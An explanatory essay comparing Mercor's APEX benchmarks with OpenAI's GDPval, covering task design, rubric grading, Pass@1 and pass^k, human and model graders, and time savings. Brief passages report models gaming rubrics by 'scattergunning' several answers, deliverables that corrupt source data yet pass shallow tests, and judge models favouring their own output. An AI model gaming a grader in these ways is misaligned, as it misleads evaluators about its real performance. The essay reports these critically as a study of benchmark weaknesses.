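# Mercor's APEX-Agents compared with earlier benchmarks of professional work

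## What these benchmarks measure and how their scores are made

APEX-Agents is a benchmark that tests AI systems on office work, using a fixed set of 480 tasks and a fixed scoring method. Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to train and test AI models, released it in January 2026. The tasks come from investment banking, management consulting and corporate law, and a model has to work through each one in a simulated workplace with its own files, mail and chat. The best model at release, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, completed 24.0% of the tasks (Vidgen, Mann et al., *APEX-Agents*, 2026).

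Two other results from the same few months are hard to reconcile with that one. *The AI Productivity Index* (Bencheck, Vidgen and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 67.0% on APEX-v1-extended, an earlier Mercor test. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (December 2025) reports that GPT-5.2 matched or beat professionals in 70.9% of comparisons on GDPval, OpenAI's own test of work from 44 occupations. Mercor also ran GPT-5.2 on APEX-Agents, where it completed 23.0% of the tasks.

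Models have since scored far above 24%. Mercor's *APEX newsletter* lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 82.4%, on a revised version of the test. The three earlier percentages differ partly because they are shares of different things. The 67% is a share of the points on a marking scheme, the 24% is a share of tasks with no point missed, and the 70.9% is a share of contests against a human.

### Tests of work beside tests of knowledge

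For years the standard test of a language model was an exam. MMLU, for example, consists of exam-style questions in dozens of subjects and is scored by comparing short answers with a key. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) credits such tests with pushing models to reason better, but adds that they often fall short of what people do in their everyday work. Bencheck and colleagues call many benchmarks "scholastic, abstract and narrow". In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) add that testing models directly on paid work might give an earlier sign of their economic effect than adoption rates and growth figures, which show a technology's effect late, sometimes by decades, as with electricity.

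These newer benchmarks start from an occupation. Professionals write a request like those they get at work, attach the accompanying material, and decide what counts as a good result. *Introducing APEX-Agents* (Foody, Vidgen and Nitski, 2026) sets the standard as work that a manager or client would accept.

Hua, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work*, point out that a correct short answer is decent evidence of a skill such as reading comprehension, whereas work leaves behind a product that somebody else has to check, file or build on. Scoring often covers only part of that product. In one task from APEX-SWE, Mercor's benchmark for software engineering, the deliverable is a script that uploads a list of users to a storage service. Six automatic tests check that the script runs and that a non-empty file arrives in the right place, but none compares the uploaded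 rows with the original list. Hua and colleagues examined all 25 public tasks of this type and found 13 in which a deliverable could alter the source data and still pass. They did not audit APEX-Agents, but any score for work depends on which parts of the product somebody chose to check.

The tests also cover less than the phrase "professional work" suggests. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* matches 29 benchmarks against the US government's list of 923 occupations and finds at least one reasonably covered task in 208 of them. About 90% of American working hours go to tasks with little or no coverage. Mercor chose the 29 benchmarks itself, left out tests that models have already mastered, and acknowledges that an incomplete list makes coverage look lower than it is. Even so, bankers, consultants and lawyers make up a small share of the workforce.

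### Agents and the software around them

In APEX-v1 and its extended version, Mercor converts the source documents to text and appends them to the prompt. The language model being tested then writes a single text reply without using tools.

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, using tools, reading what they return and deciding what to do next. It might list the files in a folder, open a spreadsheet, notice that it is last year's version, open the right one and run a calculation. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes that the abilities that make agents useful also make them harder to evaluate, because an agent acts over many turns and changes its environment as it works. An early mistake can therefore spoil the later steps.

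Mercor calls the APEX-Agents tasks long-horizon, meaning that they need many dependent steps, not that they take a person longer. Experts estimate that the average APEX-Agents task takes 1.8 hours, compared with 2.7 hours for the average APEX-v1-extended task, which the model answers in a single response.

Each APEX-Agents task is set in one of 33 worlds. A world is a simulated project workplace with the documents, messages and applications that a team would have accumulated on the job. The harness, or scaffold, is the software that connects the model to the world. It supplies the tools and standing instructions and sets the limits. In the January version, most worlds offered 63 tools across nine applications, and any attempt that ran past 250 steps counted as a failure.

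A score therefore reflects both the model and the harness it runs in. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, suspected that Mercor's large set of tools was holding models back. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026), a study of tool interfaces for office agents, used APEX-Agents tasks with its own harness and ordinary reasoning settings, and warns that its absolute scores are not directly comparable with Mercor's leaderboard. Mercor includes a similar warning with the dataset that scores may not be comparable even between different revisions of the agent software.

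### Rubrics, judges and private tasks

Both Mercor benchmarks grade by rubric, a list of true-or-false statements about the output, called criteria. The aim is to replace a vague question about quality with several narrow ones. In one of Bencheck and colleagues' published examples, a criterion requires the output to give investors' net annual return as 29.79%, and accepts anything from 29.49% to 30.09%. They compare criteria to unit tests, the small automatic checks that programmers write for their code.

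A second language model, the judge model, then decides whether the output meets each criterion. In the January version of APEX-Agents, the judge received the task, the output, a log of what the agent had changed and a single criterion, but not the steps the agent took.

Such criteria reward the presence of the right answer, so an agent can earn credit by offering several answers where the files specify one, as long as one of them matches the rubric. Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues (2026) call this scattergunning in *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1*, and the September 2026 revision has a new judge that gives such answers no credit.

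Another risk is that a model has already been trained on the test's tasks. Held-out tasks are kept private to prevent this. Mercor held out the 400 cases of APEX-v1-extended and published 100 others as samples. OpenAI released 220 of GDPval's 1,320 tasks. With APEX-Agents, Mercor published all 480 tasks along with their rubrics and model answers. Mercor's leaderboard page, *The AI Productivity Index for Agents*, describes the entire dataset as open but further down describes the full task set as staying private. The first description is correct for the January release.

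### One output, three scores

Take an invented task. A banker wants a company valuation redone with slower growth, and the rubric has four criteria, about the average for APEX-Agents. The output must

1. give the new share price,
2. give the percentage change from the old price,
3. name the year in which debt peaks, and
4. warn that the company would breach the terms of its loan.

An agent gets the first three right and misses the breach.

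Its **mean score** is 75%. This is the average share of criteria met per task, so partial work earns credit. APEX-v1-extended ranks models by mean score.

The same output fails under **Pass@1**, which is the chance that one attempt at a task meets every criterion. Meeting three of four criteria scores the same as meeting none. Vidgen and colleagues defend this by saying that all their criteria are must-haves. The defence looks sound here, because a client would care more about the breach than about the rest. It would look weaker if the missing item were the percentage change, which anyone could work out from the two prices.

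The output might still win a blind comparison with a professional's work if the professional also missed the breach or buried it in a messy spreadsheet. An output that meets all four criteria can also lose to a clearer memo. GDPval uses this kind of comparison, with graders from the relevant occupation. They see the request and the unlabelled pieces of work, and rate the model's version as better than, as good as or worse than the human's. The **win-or-tie rate** is how often they rate the model's version as better than or as good as the human's.

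Pass@1 can never be higher than the mean score on the same outputs, because every task that passes also gets full marks in the mean. The gap between them depends on how the missed criteria are spread across tasks. A model that meets three out of four criteria on every task has a mean score of 75% and a Pass@1 of zero, while one that meets every criterion on three quarters of the tasks and none on the rest scores 75% on both.

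The win-or-tie rate counts every tie in the model's favor, so a model that equals professionals scores above 50% if there are any ties. If graders call a fifth of the comparisons ties and split the rest evenly, the model scores 60%.

The threshold for a pass is a convention. *Claw-Eval* (2026), another agent benchmark, sets it at 0.75, so a task score of 75% would pass there. The same tasks can also be scored in different ways. Mercor's *Benchmarking methodology* describes a version of GDPval that uses 213 of the public tasks, replaces the human graders with a judge model, and reports a mean score, which is a different measure from OpenAI's win-or-tie rate. The APEX-Agents leaderboard page lists mean score as the main ranking metric, while Bennett and colleagues rank by Pass@1.

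### Repeated attempts

Agents can behave differently each time they attempt a task, so testers run each task several times. Two further measures describe how the results vary. Pass@k is the share of tasks that a model passes at least once in k attempts, and pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the share that it passes in all k. *τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer-service agents, introduced pass^k for work in which reliability matters more than an occasional success.

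If a model passes a task on 4 of 8 attempts, its Pass@1 on that task is 50%. The task counts fully towards Pass@8, which requires at least one success, but adds nothing to Pass^8, which requires all eight attempts to succeed.

For smaller k, the usual method is to consider every way of drawing k attempts from the 8. There are 28 possible pairs. Six consist of two passes and six of two failures, which gives

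- Pass^2 = 6/28, or 21%
- Pass@2 = 1 − 6/28, or 79%

For a task with c passes in n attempts, Pass^k is C(c, k) / C(n, k) and Pass@k is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The benchmark's figure is the average over tasks. Squaring a 50% pass rate would give 25% for Pass^2, but this method gives estimates that are too high on average when the number of attempts is small.

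Pass@1 doesn't show how consistent a model is from one attempt to the next. A model that passes every task half the time and a model that always passes the same half of the tasks both have a Pass@1 of 50%. The first will have a Pass@8 close to 100% and a Pass^8 close to zero, while the second will have 50% on both. An employer would probably prefer the second model, provided it was clear which tasks it could do.

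*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) criticizes many papers for reporting only Pass@1, often from a single run. Mercor improves on this by running each task more than once, with eight attempts per task in the January paper and three now listed on the methodology page.

### The releases and their makers

| Release | Date | Tasks | What the model produces | Main score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | September 2025 | 1,320 (220 public) | Finished files from one request | Win-or-tie rate |
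| APEX-v1 | September 2025 | 200 | Single-turn answer | Share of criteria met |
| APEX-v1-extended | December 2025 | 400 | Single-turn answer | Mean score |
| APEX-Agents | January 2026 | 480 | An agent's work in a world | Pass@1 |
| APEX-Agents 1.1 | September 2026 | 240 | An agent's work in a world | Pass@1 |

Mercor's site now uses the name APEX-1 for its single-turn benchmark.

Both makers have a financial interest in the results. OpenAI builds some of the models it tests, and GDPval was the headline figure when it launched GPT-5.2. Mercor sells to the companies whose models it ranks. Its chief executive, Brendan Foody, is a co-author of the APEX papers. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Foody (2026) describes a network of more than five million experts who are paid to train frontier models. Mercor also licenses ready-made datasets containing over 50,000 tasks.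 The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* reports gross revenue of $614 million for the first half of 2026, about 91% from makers of AI models, with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among the top customers.

A low score on a Mercor benchmark is therefore also a reason to buy Mercor's training tasks, and Mercor (2026) makes this case fairly directly by showing that training on tasks from its catalogue raises a model's APEX-Agents score. OpenAI has the opposite incentive, to publish a test on which its models look good. There is some evidence against the crudest suspicions of bias. A competitor's model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, came first in OpenAI's original GDPval results, and Mercor published the APEX-Agents tasks and the software to run them, so outsiders can check its numbers.

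## Single-turn answers graded by rubric: APEX-v1

GPT-5 scored 67.0% on a test in which the model gets everything it needs in one prompt and writes one reply. The original version of the test (1.0) and the extended version both cover four jobs: investment banking associate, management consultant, associate at a large law firm, and primary care physician. APEX-Agents keeps all of these except primary care physician.

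### How Mercor built the cases

Professionals from Mercor's own pool wrote the cases. Candidates had a 30- to 45-minute interview, and those who did well took a paid one- to two-hour test in writing prompts and rubrics. Benchek and colleagues report that the extended version had 137 contributors, up from 76, with an average of more than seven years in their industry.

Experts based the prompts on their day-to-day work, and Mercor asked them how they divide their time to get a realistic mix of tasks. According to *Introducing APEX* (Foody, Nitski and Vidgen, 2025), the prompts in version 1.0 match those estimates exactly. For example, bankers reported spending 30% of their time on financial modeling and valuation, so 30% of the banking cases are of that kind. Physicians reported spending 15% of their time on procedures and urgent interventions, and litigators 15% on court appearances and trial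 preparation, but a written reply can cover only part of that work.

The expert then found documents to go with the prompt, or wrote them if none were freely available. Cases in the extended version have 3.7 documents on average and at most 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read) of source text, or roughly 75,000 English words. All files go through a single converter so that every model reads the same text.

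Reviewers checked each prompt before its contributor wrote the rubric, then checked the rubric. For version 1.0, contributors started 300 prompts and reviewers approved 200. Contributors and reviewers disagreed most often about medicine, which matters because the grading treats the finished rubric as correct.

Experts estimated that an extended case takes 2.7 hours on average, with individual cases ranging from half an hour to 20 hours.

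Mercor also adds a standing instruction to every prompt. It tells the model not to ask follow-up questions and to use the attachments as its primary sources, and says that they include every file it needs. Mercor does this because many models often ask a question or offer a choice before doing the work, and a rubric can't grade a question. In real work, though, a junior banker who was unsure how the client wanted the profits split would be right to ask.

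### A buyout in ten numbers

Task 1588, one of the 100 sample cases Mercor published, concerns a leveraged buyout, the purchase of a company largely with borrowed money. The investment firm TPG is in talks to buy a European wholesaler of heating and air-conditioning supplies. The model receives the request and one source, a spreadsheet of the TPG team's financial projections for the company.

The request changes one assumption, setting annual payroll growth in the core business at 7% instead of 5%. It then describes two possible sales of the company, one at the end of fiscal year 2028 for 15 times EBITDA (yearly earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization) and the other a year later for 16 times. For each sale, the model has to calculate the investors' annual return, the multiple of their money they get back, the fund manager's share of the profit (the "carry"), and how much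 of the gain comes from higher earnings and how much from selling at a higher multiple.

The calculation is a chain. Higher payroll lowers earnings, earnings times the multiple gives the value of the company at the sale, and subtracting the debt leaves the equity. The prompt sets out how to divide that equity:

1. The investors get their money back, plus 8% a year, compounded.
2. Of what remains, 5% goes into an option pool for the company's managers.
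3. The fund manager takes 20% of the rest and the investors keep 80%.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that investors put in $100 million and the equity is worth $300 million after four years. The investors first receive $136 million. Of the remaining $164 million, $8.2 million goes to the option pool, $31.2 million to the fund manager and $124.6 million to the investors. The investors end up with about $261 million, which is 2.61 times what they put in and an annual return of 27.1%.

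The real rubric has ten criteria, one for each number:

| Figure | 2028 sale | Accepted range | 2029 sale | Accepted range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual return | 29.79% | 29.49–30.09% | 27.36% | 27.09–27.63% |
| Multiple of money | 2.84x | 2.81–2.87x | 3.35x | 3.32–3.39x |
| Carry ($ thousand) | 16,671 | 16,505–16,838 | 21,228 | 21,016–21,441 |
| Gain from earnings growth | 17.64% | 17.46–17.81% | 18.54% | 18.35–18.72% |
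| Gain from higher multiple | 73.88% | 73.14–74.62% | 70.81% | 70.10–71.52% |

The ranges allow about 1% on either side of the correct value, which covers rounding differences. The judge model grades one criterion at a time. It receives the criterion and the reply, but not the request or the spreadsheet, and returns a 1 or a 0 with a short reason. It cannot redo the calculation and only has to find a number in the reply and check whether it falls within the range.

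How many points a mistake loses depends on where in the chain of calculations it happens. If a model took the fund manager's 20% before setting aside the option pool, its carry would be about 5% too high in both sales, and it would miss two criteria. The published answers imply that the investors' annual return would change by only 0.2 percentage points, which is within the range, so the reply would score 80%. A single large enough error in the earnings projection would put all ten numbers out of range, and the reply would score zero.

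Other sample cases have the same problem. One from version 1.0 asks a consultant to forecast demand for plastic bottles, and its 32 criteria mostly require exact yearly figures. A response that used the wrong population growth rate would fail 22 of them. Mercor also does not weight criteria by importance. In a sample law case about a dead musician's recordings, a response gets the same credit for using a legal memo format as for concluding that the client does not currently own the copyrights. A mean score of 67% is therefore a poor guide to how many errors a model makes or how serious they are.

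### Why the two versions don't compare

Mercor changed much of the method between the two versions:

| | Version 1.0 | Extended version |
|---|---|---|
| Private cases | 200 | 400 |
| Criteria per case | 29.09 | 14.81 |
| Documents per case | 5.83 | 3.70 |
| Estimated expert time | 3.5 hours | 2.7 hours |
| Judge | Majority of o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Score for each case | Median of 3 runs | Mean of 8 runs |

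Foody, Nitski and Vidgen (2025) say in *Expanding the AI Productivity Index (APEX)* that the cases became more complex and varied. The cases may have become more varied, but the drop in documents and estimated hours doesn't suggest greater complexity. Benchek and colleagues say the number of documents fell because experts found they could build a realistic prompt by using more of a single source.

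Several of these changes could change a model's score even if the model stayed the same. With half as many criteria, each one counts for about twice as much. Mercor also trimmed the original cases of criteria it considered excessive, and if those were mostly easy to meet, scores would fall. Taking the median of three runs discards one bad run that a mean would include. The new judge might be stricter or more lenient than the old panel. Benchek and colleagues write that the new judge "maintains high performance" but give no figures for its agreement with human graders.

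Six models have scores on both versions, and the differences show how much changing the test affected the results. GPT-5 went from 64.2% to 67.0%. If the four job scores from version 1.0 are averaged for the other models, o3 gained 3.6 points and Grok 4 gained 2.2, while Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 0.8, Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 lost 3.9. A difference of three or four points between the versions is therefore weak evidence of progress. Mercor changed everything at once, so these results don't show which change mattered most.

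In the extended version, Gemini 2.5 Flash was both the judge and one of the models tested, but there is no obvious sign that it favored its own answers. It ranked eighth out of ten, and its score fell when it became the judge. The method has changed again since then, and Mercor now lists four runs per case.

### Results in November 2025

Mercor collected the extended results at the end of November 2025, with reasoning switched on and set to high where the model allowed it. These are the mean scores of the six highest-placed models:

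| Model | Overall | Banking | Law | Consulting | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 67.0% | 61.3% | 77.9% | 63.1% | 65.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 64.3% | 63.0% | 68.5% | 64.0% | 61.6% |
| Grok 4 | 63.5% | 59.6% | 70.2% | 59.8% | 64.3% |
| o3 | 63.5% | 57.7% | 75.5% | 59.0% | 61.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 63.1% | 55.2% | 74.0% | 58.4% | 64.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 59.4% | 44.3% | 77.4% | 51.9% | 64.0% |

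Every model did best in law. The most extreme case is GPT-5.1, which came within half a point of the best law score but was 19 points behind the best banking score. This is probably partly because the sample law rubric mostly requires rules and conclusions that a model can draw from the documents, while the banking rubrics require exact results from long calculations. Without a calculator or working spreadsheet, the model has to do all that arithmetic in text.

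Scores on the same case also varied from run to, run, typically with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points over eight runs, or between one and two criteria on an average rubric. The standard deviation ranged from 8.25 points for Opus 4.5 to 9.5 for Grok 4. This variation matters to somebody who uses a model once, but it has little effect on the overall score, which averages 3,200 replies. If the runs are independent, the resulting standard error is about 9.05 / √3200, or 0.16 points.

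A bigger source of uncertainty is the choice of cases, since another 400 would give somewhat different scores. Mercor's *Frontier data for frontier AI*, which lists Gemini 4 Argon first at 81.1% in late 2026, puts the margin at 2.0 points either way. Comparisons between models can be more precise, because all the models answer the same cases. Benchek and colleagues found a statistically significant difference in 35 of the 45 possible pairs of models, after correcting for the number of comparisons. Still, only 1.2 points separate second place from fifth, so the order of those four models is weak evidence of which is better.

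That order changes when the models are ranked by mean z-score. A z-score measures how far a model's score on a case is from the average of all models, in standard deviations. GPT-5 stays first, but Opus 4.5 rises from fifth to second. Z-scores give extra weight to cases on which the models score close together. Such cases can be easy, so the rise doesn't imply that Opus 4.5 is particularly strong on the hardest cases, although Benchek and colleagues take it as a sign of this.

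GPT-5 scored 65.7% on the 100 sample cases, close to its main result on the private ones, but Opus 4.5 dropped from 63.1% to 54.7% and GPT-5.1 from 59.4% to 48.2%. The ranking hardly changed. Outsiders can therefore use the sample cases to get a fair idea of a new model's rank, but they can't count on reproducing its leaderboard score.

### What a single reply leaves untested

The design is fairly good at isolating a model's ability to apply professional knowledge and reason through a problem when the right documents are already in the prompt. A model can't fail by opening the wrong folder or struggling with an unfamiliar tool.

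For the same reason, APEX-v1 cannot measure whether a model would have found those documents. Benchek and colleagues acknowledge that scores would be lower in a live setting, where finding the right information would be much harder. In Mercor's January 2026 results, GPT-5's mean score on APEX-Agents, which uses different tasks, was 32.9%.

The test is also a limited measure of the finished product. TPG's team would presumably want the new scenarios in its spreadsheet, where someone could check the formulas and try a third sale date. The model returns text, and the rubric checks ten numbers in it, so a reply with the right numbers and a muddled explanation gets full marks.

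Rubrics can also require more than the client requested. In a sample medical case from version 1.0, the parents of a six-year-old with asthma and repeated infections return to the clinic, and the task is to give the right laboratory tests, the likely diagnosis and the treatment. One of the rubric's 35 criteria requires the reply to mention that a certain type of immune cell may be scarce in the suspected disease. A good doctor might well leave that out. Mercor attributes most of the failures in medicine to a lack of depth, but some of that apparent lack of depth may be brevity.

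Long replies, by contrast, could gain extra points because version 1.0 had no criteria that deducted points for false or irrelevant statements. Mercor was already calling this scattergunning in 2025, and its researchers noticed that two models, Qwen 3 235B and DeepSeek R1, scored well with repetitive and sometimes off-topic replies. They then tested whether length predicted score and found that it explained only 2% of the variation. This suggests that length generally mattered little, but it doesn't rule out that models could gain points by offering several answers to one question, which need not take many words.

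The value of a 67% score to an employer is also unclear. Foody and colleagues suggest that a reply scoring 60% could save a consultant time as a first draft, while a medical report with errors might take up more of a doctor's time than it saves. The extended results don't include Pass@1 either, so they don't show how many replies met every criterion.

Foody and colleagues concluded from version 1.0 that no model met the "production bar" for automating work in the four professions. They may have been right, but neither release reports how professionals would score on the same rubrics. A banker given 2.7 hours would also lose points, and without knowing how many, we cannot tell how far a model scoring 67% falls below a professional.

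## Blind comparison with professionals' work: GDPval

GDPval's graders compare a model's work with a professional's, which gives it the human baseline that APEX-v1 lacks. They can consider qualities that are hard to write into a rubric, such as whether a slide is easy to read. But the score depends on how good the professional's work was and on the graders' judgment.

### How OpenAI built the tasks

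OpenAI chose the work in GDPval by its economic value. Patwardhan and colleagues started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, they looked for the occupations with the highest total earnings among those done mostly on a computer. To identify these, they had GPT-4o label every task in the US government's descriptions of the occupations as digital or not. An occupation qualified if at least 60% of its work was digital, with important and frequent tasks counting for more. Workers in the resulting 44 occupations earn a total of about $3 trillion a year. They include lawyers, software developers, industrial engineers and audio technicians.

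The professionals who wrote the tasks had at least four years of experience, and 14 on average. OpenAI accepted fewer than one applicant in ten. Each contributor turned real work into a request, attached any reference files and supplied the finished product. At least three reviewers then checked each task. One of them, from the same occupation, had to confirm that a colleague could complete it using the request and any reference files.

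GDPval contains 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation. OpenAI published five per occupation, 220 in all, and based its original results on them. The public tasks involve 26 of the 41 broad work activities in the government's database, but only 208 of 1,470 specific tasks, or 14%.

Patwardhan and colleagues give the average working time as 7 hours, but list it in their appendix as 8.6 hours for the full set and 9.5 for the public tasks. A few very long tasks raise these averages. Half of the tasks in the full set take four hours or less, and the longest takes 605 hours.

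About two-thirds of the tasks come with at least one reference file. The output is usually a file too, such as a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a PDF. One public task, given in full on Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* page, is for the sound technician of a touring band. The band's managers need a one-page stage plot, a diagram that shows each venue where to put the equipment. The request describes the setup for each of the five musicians. The drummer, for example, sings but doesn't use in-ear monitors, and so needs a microphone and a floor speaker at about the ten o'clock position. The plot also has to list every input and output, with the floor speakers numbered counterclockwise from stage right.

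A rubric could check the numbering. It would be harder to write true-or-false statements that test whether a stagehand in a hurry could follow the diagram, but a grader who has worked on stages can judge that at a glance.

### The models have tools

Unlike APEX-v1, GDPval allows models to use tools. OpenAI's models could search the web and run code, with dozens of software libraries for handling spreadsheets, PDFs, audio, maps and 3D designs. Patwardhan and colleagues ran Claude through Anthropic's ordinary web app to use its file-creation feature. They gave no such details for Google's Gemini or xAI's Grok, as Brand and Burnham point out. Some of the differences between the companies' results may therefore come from the software around the models.

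The models need these tools. In one task that Brand and Burnham summarize, an account manager at a medical equipment maker has to prepare a quote for a client. The prices are in an attached spreadsheet, but the quote must also meet World Health Organization standards that the model has to find online. The model then has to produce an Excel file. A model doing this is working as an agent, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) also describes GDPval as a test of agents.

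Each GDPval request, though, comes with all the internal material the model needs and nothing irrelevant, so the model doesn't have to search a company's folders. GPT-5.2 had tools on both GDPval and APEX-Agents, so the presence of tools can't explain the gap between its two scores.

### How graders compare the work

For the original results, each model attempted every public task three times, and three graders, who also had the reference files, judged each attempt. That makes nine comparisons per task and 1,980 per model. Each comparison averaged more than an hour, so testing one model took roughly a working year of expert time.

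The grading is only partly blind. OpenAI removed model names from the files but didn't change the style or content. Its own models used a lot of em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself as Grok. Graders could sometimes have guessed which work came from an AI and let their views about AI affect their judgment.

Brand and Burnham think the win-or-tie rate is the most informative figure, because on some tasks there is little room to improve on the human's work. If a professional has already prepared a correct and tidy quote, a model can hardly do better than match it.

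Adding wins and ties together can also hide differences. Brand and Burnham break down the scores of two versions of GPT-5.2:

| Model | Wins | Ties | Wins or ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 50% | 21% | 71% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 60% | 14% | 74% |

The Pro version is only three points ahead on the headline measure but ten points ahead on outright wins.

Graders often disagree with each other. Patwardhan and colleagues count a model's win as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and calculate the agreement between two graders' verdicts, H₁ and H₂, as

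1 − |H₁ − H₂|

Two identical verdicts score 1, opposite verdicts score 0, and a tie paired with a win or a loss scores 0.5. The average score is 71%, which is fairly modest because two graders tossing coins would average 50%.

Graders also agree more easily on weak models. GPT-4o won only about one comparison in eight, so two graders who each voted against it at random seven times out of eight, without opening the files, would agree 78% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues found the highest agreement on the least capable models, which suggests that grading gets harder as models improve.

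Some of this disagreement is probably a matter of taste, since two experienced lawyers can prefer different memos without either being wrong. Random disagreement mostly averages out over 1,980 comparisons, but it also moves scores towards 50%, which raises a weak model's score and lowers a strong one's.

Because human grading is expensive, OpenAI also built an automated grader using GPT-5. On average, it agrees with human graders 66% of the time, five points below the rate at which human graders agree with each other. It did worse on the output of OpenAI's more capable models, which Patwardhan and colleagues connect to earlier evidence that models tend to favor their own answers. They marked 12 of the 220 tasks as unsuitable for automated grading, including some that need internet access or programming languages other than Python, and they still recommend human graders.

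### The first results

Claude Opus 4.1 came first in September 2025, winning or tying 47.6% of comparisons. GPT-5 scored 39.0%, o3 35.2%, o4-mini 29.1% and GPT-4o 12.5%. Patwardhan and colleagues call the last four figures win rates, which they define as excluding ties, so the gap between Claude and GPT-5 may be smaller than it looks.

Claude did particularly well on appearance, such as page formatting and slide layout, and GPT-5 on accuracy. GPT-5 was the strongest on plain text and Claude on every other type of file. Claude, Gemini and Grok most often lost because they had not fully followed the instructions, and Gemini and Grok frequently promised a file but did not deliver it. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors, some of which a longer prompt later fixed.

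Win rates were highest on tasks that take a professional less than two hours, and they fell steadily as tasks got longer. APEX-Agents tasks take experts 1.8 hours on average, which makes the low scores on that benchmark more surprising. If working time determined difficulty, APEX-Agents should be easier for models than GDPval.

A lost comparison doesn't mean that the work was useless. Patwardhan and colleagues gave a sample of GPT-5's losses to a second set of experts and asked how bad they were:

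- About 3% were catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud.
- About 26% were bad and unfit for use.
- Roughly 48% were acceptable, although the professional's version was better.
- In 23% of cases, the second expert disagreed with the first and preferred GPT-5's version.

GPT-5 lost at most 61% of its comparisons. If the sample is typical, no more than 18% of all its outputs were losses that the experts considered bad or catastrophic, and no more than about 2% were catastrophic. Even a 2% rate of catastrophic failure would be far too high for a hospital or a law firm. The study covers only GPT-5's losses, so there is no equivalent figure for the professionals.

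### How much time a model saves

A model that loses most comparisons can still be worth using if its work is quick to check. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate the time saved by assuming that a professional asks the model for a draft, reviews it, and does the whole task alone if the draft isn't good enough. The expected time is

T = M + R + (1 − w) × H

where M is the time the model takes, R is the time needed to review its work, w is the model's win rate and H is the time a professional needs without help.

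For the public tasks, H averages 404 minutes and R averages 109. GPT-5 works 90 times as fast as a person, which puts M at about 4.5 minutes. With a win rate of 0.39, the expected time is

4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 360 minutes

With GPT-5, the professional finishes about 1.12 times as fast (404 / 360). GPT-5 appears 90 times as fast when the time spent checking its work is left out, but reviewing and redoing that work takes up nearly all of the time saved.

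The same formula gives a rough idea of what a better model would save. The last three rows of this table are an illustration, because they keep GPT-5's speed and the same review time:

| Win rate | Expected time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.39 (GPT-5) | 360 minutes | 1.12 times |
| 0.60 | 275 minutes | 1.47 times |
| 0.74 | 219 minutes | 1.85 times |
| 1.00 | 114 minutes | 3.56 times |

The middle rows use GPT-5.2 Pro's outright win rate (0.60) and its win-or-tie rate (0.74). The first fits the paper's definition of w better, but the second seems fairer because a professional who receives a draft as good as their own has no reason to redo it.

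Even a model that always beat the professional would save less than three-quarters of the time, because somebody would still spend 109 minutes checking its work. Generating the draft takes less than five minutes, so a faster model would hardly help. Halving the review time would help more, raising the speed-up at a win rate of 0.74 from 1.85 to 2.46 times.

Below a win rate of about 28%, reviewing the model's work takes more time than the model saves. GPT-4o's win rate was below this level, and using it would have slowed professionals to 0.87 times their normal speed.

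The formula rests on several debatable assumptions. It treats every loss as a complete redo, although experts rated about half of GPT-5's losses as acceptable. It also takes its review time from graders who were seeing the task for the first time, and someone who had written the request would probably need less. These two assumptions make the model look less useful than it is. But the formula also leaves out the cost of a catastrophic mistake that the reviewer misses, which could outweigh the savings from many good drafts.

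Patwardhan and colleagues also calculate the speed-up if the professional keeps asking for new drafts until one is good enough. For GPT-5, it rises to 1.39 times. The calculation assumes each new draft is as likely to succeed as the first. A model that fails because a task is too hard for it will probably fail again, though a professional can also improve the request after seeing what went wrong.

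### OpenAI's later scores

OpenAI made GDPval a selling point within three months. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI launched GPT-5.2 under growing pressure from Google and Anthropic, less than a month after GPT-5.1, and that the new model did particularly well on complicated professional tasks. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.4* gives 70.9% for both GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex, and 83.0% for GPT-5.4, which The Next Web (2026) reported on March 5.

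The latest official score appears to be the one for GPT-5.5, from April 23, 2026. OpenAI published these win-or-tie rates:

| Model | Wins or ties |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 82.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 82.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% |

OpenAI's best score had risen from about 39% to 85% in seven months. That increase is much too large to be due to chance, but the order of the top five means little, because with 220 tasks the standard error on a score of 84.9% could be as high as 2.4 points. Both Pro versions, which OpenAI sells for harder work, scored slightly below the standard ones. Brand and Burnham also note that OpenAI doesn't state how many graders it has used since the original paper.

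Patwardhan and colleagues presented the win rate as a measure with no upper limit, since stronger models could one day replace the professionals as the baseline. As long as the baseline is human, the measure has a practical limit, because a model cannot win or tie more than 100% of the time and graders disagree so often that even consistently better work would lose some comparisons.

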